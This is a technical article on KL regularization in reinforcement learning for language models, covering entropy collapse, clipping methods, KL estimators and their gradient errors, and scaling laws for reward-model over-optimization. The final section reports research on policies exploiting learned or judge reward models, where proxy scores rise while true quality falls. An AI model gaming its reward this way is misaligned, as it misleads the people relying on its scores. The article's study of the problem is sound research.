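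In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned to give both about equally often in many MARA runs. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions, and compared MARA with two standard policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO. The first column of results below is the score from a reward model not used in training (standard error about 0.1). The second is an estimate of how many of ten answers were meaningfully different (about 0.25), and the third is the average distance in meaning between answers (about 0.009).

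| Method | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the held-out reward, and its forward-KL version gave the most distinct answers, but neither version restored the base model's semantic diversity. GRPO and RLOO had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little lost diversity to recover by that measure.

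The gains in drug design were also modest. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the established method REINVENT. REINVENT scored higher on a measure of how widely the molecules differ in structure, with 67 to MARA's 59.

MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, but this may not equalize the probabilities of the ideas they express. If one solution has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets a hundred times as much probability, just as an action gets more probability under an entropy bonus when it is duplicated. MARA also stops penalizing strange text once the text's reward passes the threshold, so it depends more on the reward being right.

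### Matching the filtered model with another divergence

If the filtered model is the goal, training cannot minimize the reverse KL to it directly, because that divergence is infinite. The forward KL is finite, and minimizing it amounts to supervised training on correct answers drawn from the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT, which train on a model's own high-reward answers, as approximations of this approach. The approach requires many samples on hard problems, where the base model is rarely correct.

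Dymetman also describes two sets of experiments with other divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, used a family of divergences between the forward KL and the reverse KL. They found that those closer to the forward KL gave more diversity, with a trade-off between precision and coverage. Li and colleagues found that a forward KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, improved both single-answer accuracy and pass@k.

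The trade-off is steep in the three-token example. Among policies that cannot condition the third token on the first, the one with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model has a divergence of about 1.0, but it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. The collapsed policy is almost always correct, but its divergence is 6.3.

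## Entropy collapse during training and whether to keep the KL term

Training can narrow a model's answers long before the model reaches the optimum of a regularized objective, even if that optimum is diverse. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy early in training. Once a model gives nearly the same answer every time, it has few alternatives to learn from and its progress stalls. The problem is most prominent in training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, where many teams have also dropped the KL penalty toward the base model.

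Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm here, samples several answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage, its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes tokens in answers with positive advantage more likely and tokens in answers with negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

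### Why the updates reduce entropy

A language model's probabilities are the softmax of a set of numbers called logits, one for each action. If an update changes the logit of action a by a small amount δ(a), the action's probability changes by about π(a)(δ(a) − E_π[δ]). Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π(a), δ(a)),

where the covariance is over actions sampled from π. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combined this with the logit changes that training produces. With a learning rate η and a separate logit for every state and action, the natural policy gradient changes each logit by ηA(a), where A is the advantage. Hence

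change in H ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

Entropy falls if the actions that the model already favors also tend to have high advantages.

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If only the first is correct, the advantages (before dividing by the standard deviation) are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and entropy falls by about 0.31η. If only the third is correct, entropy rises by about 0.15η. The first case is more common for a capable base model.

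The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a), so when two actions have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gets the larger increase. If two correct answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 and each has an advantage of 0.1, their logits rise by 0.07η and 0.02η. The update widens the gap between two equally good answers, whereas the exact KL-regularized optimum keeps the base model's odds between them.

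Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training a 7-billion-parameter model, treating each whole answer as one action. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed very similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easy prompts.

A real language model shares its parameters across all contexts, so its logits do not move independently. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) drops the assumption of independent logits and similarly concludes that entropy collapses by default once positive advantages dominate training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports entropy changes that contradict the covariance prediction because clipping updates also affects entropy.

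### A law linking accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus and set the KL coefficient to zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They fitted the relation between validation accuracy R and entropy H with

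R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data but not on which of the tested algorithms they used. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

The loss of entropy and the plateau could both happen because the model has learned to solve the problems within its reach, so the close fit does not prove that running out of entropy causes the plateau. Cui and colleagues also say that the law may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with data from other policies.

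Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They used an adjustable bonus to keep a math model's entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and ended higher than in a run whose entropy collapsed. The law therefore describes training without intervention rather than a fixed tradeoff between entropy and accuracy.

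Low entropy is not always harmful. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy close to zero early in training, yet the model still solved 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark.

### Clipping and covariance controls

GRPO inherits a clipping rule from PPO. The update stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1 + ε times the old probability, and stops lowering it once it falls below 1 − ε times the old probability, with ε usually 0.2. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, notes that the upper limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the limit applies, while one at 0.9 can rise to nearly 1. DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises only the upper limit. When Jin, Gao and colleagues raised the upper limit's ε from 0.2 to 0.28,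 entropy increased instead of collapsing.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. They propose two methods:

- **Clip-Cov** picks a few high-covariance tokens at random and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original setting as 2 tokens in 10,000.
- **KL-Cov** applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. The penalty is toward the policy that generated the answers, not toward the base model.

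verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for a training library, gives Cui and colleagues' results. The averages cover seven math benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

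When entropy under GRPO had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. The gains were larger for the larger model, though not uniform. Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on one benchmark, AMC, at both model sizes.

Neither method guarantees stable training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a Clip-Cov run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit. Because nearly all of them were wrong, most groups had no reward differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely found any tokens to clip. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends Clip-Cov but warns that it only slows some collapses, and advises reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

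### Why a plain entropy bonus is hard to tune

Cui and colleagues found that adding an entropy bonus αH to the objective was ineffective against entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues explain that a small α has no effect, while a large α makes entropy rise sharply.

The size of the vocabulary helps explain why the useful range is so narrow. Suppose that at some position in an answer one token is right, and each of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would lower the expected reward by D. Under the entropy-regularized optimum, the odds of choosing a wrong token are 50,256 × exp(−D/α). The table applies this to every position in a 1,000-token answer.

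| Temperature α | Chance of a wrong token at each position | Expected wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| D/20 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| D/15 | 1.5% | 15 |
| D/12 | 24% | 240 |
| D/10 | 70% | 700 |

Doubling the temperature turns a mostly clean answer into nonsense. D also varies from token to token, because a wrong digit can ruin a calculation while an odd adverb may do little harm. A temperature that keeps the digits right may therefore still make the adverbs random, and lowering it enough to fix the adverbs leaves it with almost no effect on the digits.

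To keep entropy steady, Jin, Gao and colleagues used an entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a threshold. Its coefficient grows while entropy is below that threshold and shrinks otherwise, much like the temperature tuning in soft actor-critic.

Keeping entropy high does not by itself improve the answers. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) finds that Clip-Higher prevents collapse, but performance still stalls later. It also warns of the opposite failure, "entropy explosion", in which excessive randomness weakens the learning signal.

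### The case for dropping the KL penalty

DAPO removes the KL penalty toward the base model, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, also drops it. One of the original reasons for the penalty was to keep answers in the region where a learned reward model is valid, but this reason doesn't apply when a program checks the answers.

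The KL penalty grows with the length of the answer. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats. Even at β = 0.001, this subtracts 1 unit of reward, enough to cancel the reward for a correct answer. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the KL term because its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

### Keeping the penalty and moving the reference

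Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and resets the optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also studies prolonged training and adds two methods from DAPO, which sets separate upper and lower clipping limits and removes prompts that the model always or never solves.

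In the one-step problem, resetting the reference over n exact rounds had the same effect as dividing β by n. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in practice, lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i worked better than a fixed β, but resetting the reference worked better still. The two schedules have the same optimum in every round, so the difference must come from how training reaches it. However, the experiment used a learned reward model, and the proposed explanation is that resets keep the policy near answers that this model scores accurately. The advantage may be smaller when a program checks the answers.

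### Diversity, accuracy and the quality of the base model

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off in a small setting where they could count every correct answer. A one-layer transformer had to find a path between two nodes of a 100-node graph. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but eventually produced only one path for each pair. Continued training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. With the penalty, it kept producing many different paths but made more mistakes on the training pairs.

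They also proved that, without the penalty, diversity never recovers on average once the model reaches perfect accuracy. Their algorithm gives each correct path a reward of 1 without subtracting an average, so whichever path the model happens to sample becomes more likely, and these chance differences accumulate. GRPO would not have this problem, because its advantages are zero when every answer in a group is correct.

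Wang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty helps when the base model is capable and can hinder learning when it is weak. According to the formula for the exact optimum, if β = 0.1 and the base model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 99.96% of the time. If the base model is right once in a million attempts, the optimal policy is right only about 2% of the time.

### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

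Training on one task can damage a model's other abilities. As Dymetman notes, the objective does not depend on the base model when β is zero, so nothing in it discourages such forgetting.

Training on the model's own samples may itself limit forgetting. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Of the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the base model, even without an explicit penalty. Supervised training moved the model further from the base and led to more forgetting.

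Whether a KL penalty helps further may depend on its direction. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three models on math and then on general chat. In the table, 100 means a model kept all the math ability it had before chat training, and 0 means it did as badly as with no KL penalty. The last column shows CoKL, a new method that applies a forward KL only to the relative probabilities of correct answers.

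| Model size | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 | 75 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 | 46 |

The usual reverse KL penalty helped the two smaller models but made the largest one forget more than it did without one. One benchmark accounts for much of the −340, but the score was negative on all three benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model also learned less about chat with this penalty than without it. These results cover one sequence of tasks and fairly small models, so they show that a reverse KL penalty can fail to prevent forgetting, not that it usually does.

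### When the reward itself favors low entropy

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty under especially difficult conditions. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for confidence in its own programs, without checking whether the programs worked. Accuracy rose at first, but all four versions of this reward eventually led to collapse. With most versions, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 within 100 steps.

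A KL coefficient of 0.005 slowed entropy collapse for some rewards but did not prevent it for any. For two of the four rewards, it gave the best final accuracy, 14.2% and 14.1%, compared with 13.9% and 13.3% without the penalty. In those runs, it stopped the answers from growing to the length limit, but they became very short instead. For a third reward, it lowered final accuracy from 13.9% to 12.7%. GRPO with a reward based on real tests of the programs kept its entropy high for about 100 steps without a KL penalty, so the choice of reward mattered more than the penalty.

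### Practice in 2026

Recent recipes for training agents mostly set β to zero. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither the penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. However, the training library open-instruct still has a fixed coefficient of 0.05.

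The main concern has shifted from distance from the base model to distance from the policy that generated the training data. The two policies can differ because the model may be updated while an agent is still working on a task, which may take more than 20 turns. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave a token out of the update if its probabilities under the two policies differ too much.

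## Estimating the KL penalty and its gradient from samples

Teams that keep a KL penalty have to estimate it from the model's own answers. Some common methods estimate the penalty's value correctly but give a gradient that points in the wrong direction or averages to zero. The error is easy to miss because the KL values in the training logs look correct.

Computing the KL penalty exactly would require summing over every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. Training software instead samples answers from the policy and averages a quantity computed for each one.

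### Three estimators

For an answer y sampled from the policy π, let ℓ = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This is the sum of the log-ratios of the answer's tokens, which both models provide. John Schulman described three estimators of the reverse KL in a 2020 blog post:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ½ℓ²
- k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + ℓ

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, although single values can be negative. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This addition averages zero over samples from π, so k3 has the same average as k1, but k3 is never negative. k2 is biased but accurate when the two policies are close.

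Suppose there are two possible tokens, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives the first 0.55. The KL divergence is then 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 is about 0.1, or 20 times the KL divergence, while that of k3 is only about 0.0007, and this low noise made k3 popular.

k3's advantage over k1 can disappear when the policies are further apart. If the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.9, the standard deviations are 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 can even have infinite variance. They sampled 10,000 points from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 and estimated its divergence from one with a standard deviation of 1. In four runs, the measured standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27.

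When the policy is very close to the reference, the rounding error in computing k3 can be larger than k3 itself. For a log-ratio of 0.0001, k3 is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, recommends computing k3 from a series in this case. Amos did not measure the effect on training, and notes that the reward gradient may dominate when the policies are this close.

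### The gradient has two terms

A change in the policy's parameters affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each answer, and it changes how often each answer occurs. The gradient is therefore

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π(y)].

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed. If βk is instead subtracted from the reward as a plain number, the policy-gradient update gives only the second term. Training on human preferences with PPO usually puts k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

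The result depends on the estimator:

- **k1.** Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The first term vanishes, so k1 in the reward gives the whole KL gradient and k1 in the loss gives only noise.
- **k2.** Its gradient is ℓ ∇log π, whose average is the true KL gradient. k2 in the loss is therefore correct, even though k2 is biased as an estimate of the value.
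- **k3.** Its gradient is (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the forward KL. k3 in the reward gives what remains, the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

### One token worked out

Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. Let the policy's probability of A be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a logit. Raising θ changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.9. The KL divergence is 0.368, and its derivative with respect to θ is

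0.9 × 0.1 × (log 1.8 − log 0.2) ≈ 0.198.

Training subtracts β times this gradient, so a positive number lowers θ and moves the policy toward the reference.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

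With k3 in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign. The policy already chooses B too rarely, but k3 penalizes B by 2.391 and A by only 0.143, so the update makes B even rarer. k1 avoids this because it is negative for B and so acts as a bonus.

Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, since −0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198. But k3's noise reduction is lost, because the two contributions from each sample add up to ℓ ∇log π, the same as with k1 in the reward.

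Tang and Munos also show that when k3 is used in the loss, its expected gradient comes entirely from π_ref/π − 1, the term added to reduce variance. Multiplying this term by any number c leaves the estimate of the KL value unbiased but makes the expected gradient c times the forward-KL gradient. In the example, the expected gradient is 0.4 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 2 and 0 for c = 0.

The placement of the KL penalty can also change how strong it is for a given β. GRPO divides the rewards, but not the KL loss, by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of answers. If 10% of the answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the penalty acts like one with coefficient 0.3β used with the original rewards. If half the answers earn 1, the equivalent coefficient is 0.5β.

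### From one token to a whole answer

A separate KL loss for each token ignores how the choice of that token affects the KL divergence at later tokens. Suppose the policy and the reference both start an answer with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, their continuations have the same distribution, and after B, their continuations have a KL divergence of 1. The divergence for the whole answer is 0.5, and the policy could reduce it by choosing B less often. The loss on the first token has zero gradient because both models assign the same probabilities there, but the gradient of the whole answer's divergence with respect to the logit of B is 0.25.

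k1 in the reward accounts for this effect if each token's update includes the penalties on later tokens. k2 in the loss does not if the software applies it token by token. Liu and colleagues proved that the two methods agree for a whole answer treated as a single action. The distinction is the same as the one between counting future entropy in a value and adding an entropy bonus only to the current update. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps the two effects separate in its derivation and includes both.

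Tang and Munos tested the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence. Putting k3 in the loss made little progress. A correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence, and gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced it faster. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), which is also about training one model to imitate another, uses the negative of k1 as its reward.

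### Errors in public code

Tang and Munos traced the practice of differentiating KL estimates to open-source projects, including the training libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. Later papers copied these loss designs. The practice is appealing because an unbiased estimate of a quantity looks like a suitable loss for minimizing it.

Other libraries offer correct options. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenRLHF has adopted k2 in the loss, and ProRL combines it with periodic resets of the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that put k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. The gradient depends on both the estimator and its placement, so an engineer has to check both.

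### How the choices affect training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Every update in these runs used answers sampled from the current policy. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on math and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles asynchronously, using answers from older versions of the policy and β = 0.005.

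| Method | Expected gradient with fresh answers | Training with fresh answers | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some β | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |

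With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. According to the main text, Qwen was stable at 0.05 and 0.1 and unstable at 0.3 and 1, but a figure caption lists the unstable values as 0.1 and 1. In its stable runs, Qwen performed about as well as it did without a KL term, as expected given the zero gradient.

When Shah and colleagues made four updates on each batch of answers, putting k1 in the loss made Qwen collapse at every β they tried. This may be because k1's average gradient is zero only when the answers come from the current policy. When they come from an older policy, minimizing log π pushes the current policy away from the older one. If the older policy chose A with probability 0.90 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.95, the average gradient is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so gradient descent makes A even more likely.

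Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of math problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.2% in math and 19.1% in the sciences. For Llama, it was 15.9% in math and 3.7% in the sciences. k1 in the reward also did better in the asynchronous math runs.

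In another test on Qwen at β = 0.1, adding k1 or k3 to both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone. This supports the view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. But two methods with the same β can differ in the strength of their penalty as well as its direction. Larger coefficients lowered performance in these experiments, so a difference in strength could account for part of the gap. Shah and colleagues compared the models' entropy and their forward KL from the reference, but neither measure explained the gap.

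Liu and colleagues got a different ranking on benchmarks. They trained math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using β = 0.5 and freshly sampled answers. Using k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than using k3 did, and its rewards varied less, but k3 scored slightly higher on average. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.0% on math before training, 29.6% with k2, 31.4% with k3 and 41.4% with no penalty. At such a high β, enforcing the penalty more faithfully probably kept the model too close to a weak starting point.

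### Why k3 in the loss often works

k3 in the loss still pulls the policy toward the reference. Its average gradient at each token is the gradient of a real divergence, the forward KL, which is zero only when the two models agree. With no reward, it therefore has the same solution as the intended penalty.

The two gradients are also nearly equal when the policies are close. If the reference gives token A a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.55, the correct gradient is 0.0497 and k3 in the loss gives 0.05. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math at β = 0.001 and found almost the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence with k3 in the loss as with a correct gradient. They attribute this to the small divergence in those runs and expect larger differences in long training.

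When the policy is further from the reference, the methods differ in both optimum and noise. In Tang and Munos's experiments with 100 possible actions, k3 in the loss converged to the optimum of the forward-KL objective instead of the intended target. The noise comes from the factor multiplying ∇log π, which is ℓ for k1 in the reward and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. The table gives these factors for a sampled token with a reference probability of 0.5.

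| Policy's probability of the token | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | −1.6 | −4 |
| 0.001 | −6.2 | −499 |

If the policy chooses A 99.9% of the time and B otherwise, k3 in the loss pulls more weakly than k1 in the reward on almost every sample, but very strongly on the roughly one in a thousand where the policy chooses B. The average pull is far stronger than the correct one, but a small batch will usually contain no B samples. This may be why Liu and colleagues observed a weaker constraint with k3. When stability matters most, they suggest a penalty from the MiniMax-01 model, whose factor is π − π_ref, which always lies between −1 and 1.

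### Answers from an older policy

Most large training runs reuse answers for several updates or generate them asynchronously, so the answers come from an older policy. The gradient formulas average over the current policy and therefore need a correction. Suppose the older policy chose A with probability 0.8, the current policy chooses it with probability 0.9, and the reference gives it 0.5. Without a correction, the average gradient is 0.337 instead of 0.198 with k2 in the loss, and 0.756 instead of 0.4 with k3.

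The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, w = π/π_old, which is 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B in this example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, note that GRPO applies this weight to its reward term but not to its KL term. Liu and colleagues note that putting the KL penalty in the reward avoids this omission, because PPO's weights and clipping then apply to both the reward and the penalty.

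Multiplying k3 by w corrects two errors at once, provided the software also differentiates w. The derivative of w is w ∇log π, which supplies the missing second term of the gradient. The result for each token is

∇(w k3) = w ℓ ∇log π,

the importance-weighted gradient of the reverse KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the same device with fresh answers, where the weight has a value of 1 but a nonzero derivative.

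*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using this correction in a large training run. Without it, tokens that the current policy had made much less likely than the reference received very large weights in the gradient, and the resulting noise degraded the model's answers over time. If a token's probability is 0.5 under the reference, 0.01 under the older policy and 0.001 under the current policy, the factor on ∇log π is −499 with uncorrected k3 in the loss and about −0.62 with the correction.

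Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that their corrected objectives achieve up to 6 percentage points higher accuracy than DAPO on the AIME competition problems. Their method also changes the clipping rule and updates the reference during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the KL correction alone.

Weighting each token separately still leaves the gradient for whole answers biased, as Shah and colleagues note, because the older policy also generated the text before each token. An exact correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens in the answer. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy, the combined weight is about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate the update.

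Some methods avoid importance weights by using the same equation as direct preference optimization (DPO), which links each answer's reward to its log-ratio under the target distribution. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) describes objectives that take the older policy as the reference and use the old answers to train the current policy's log-ratio toward the value given by this equation. Since the equation holds for each answer separately, how often each one appears in the data does not matter as long as the model can satisfy the equation for all of them. If it cannot, the older policy's sampling frequencies determine which answers the model fits best.

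## Why a small KL divergence does not protect against a wrong reward

A correct KL gradient keeps a model near its reference, but a nearby policy can still give bad answers. A learned reward model is a proxy for what people want, and researchers rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy among answers that this model scores accurately. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) says that limiting the divergence prevents over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls the penalty the most common remedy. However, KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make rare answers far more common with only a small increase in the divergence, and the reward model may be badly wrong about those answers.

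### Over-optimization curves

Measuring over-optimization requires many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

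They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d),

PPO: d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's score at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the base score at e², or about 7.4, times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

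When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

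Later experiments had similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1. At every coefficient, evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar exploitation of the training judge.

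### How far the data can support optimization

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof of why the gain grows at most like √KL. Suppose that rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the one-step problem, no policy's score exceeds β log Z, so for every β > 0,

gain ≤ β KL + σ²/(2β).

The bound is tightest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it gives gain ≤ σ√(2 KL). This derivation explains the square root, which the Bayesian account of fine-tuning left unexplained.

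The amount of preference data sets a second limit. In their model, M comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM), so collecting a hundred times as many comparisons justifies adding only about 4.6 nats.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the result may not hold exactly for reinforcement learning. Since p is unknown in practice, an engineer can use the formula to scale a budget but not to choose the initial one.

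### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

The usual formula for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model can be derived by ranking the base model's possible answers by reward. For any answer, u is the share of possible answers that score below it. If no two answers tie and each is very unlikely, u is uniform for an ordinary sample and has density n uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n samples. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over selected answers. Since the average of log u over those answers is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

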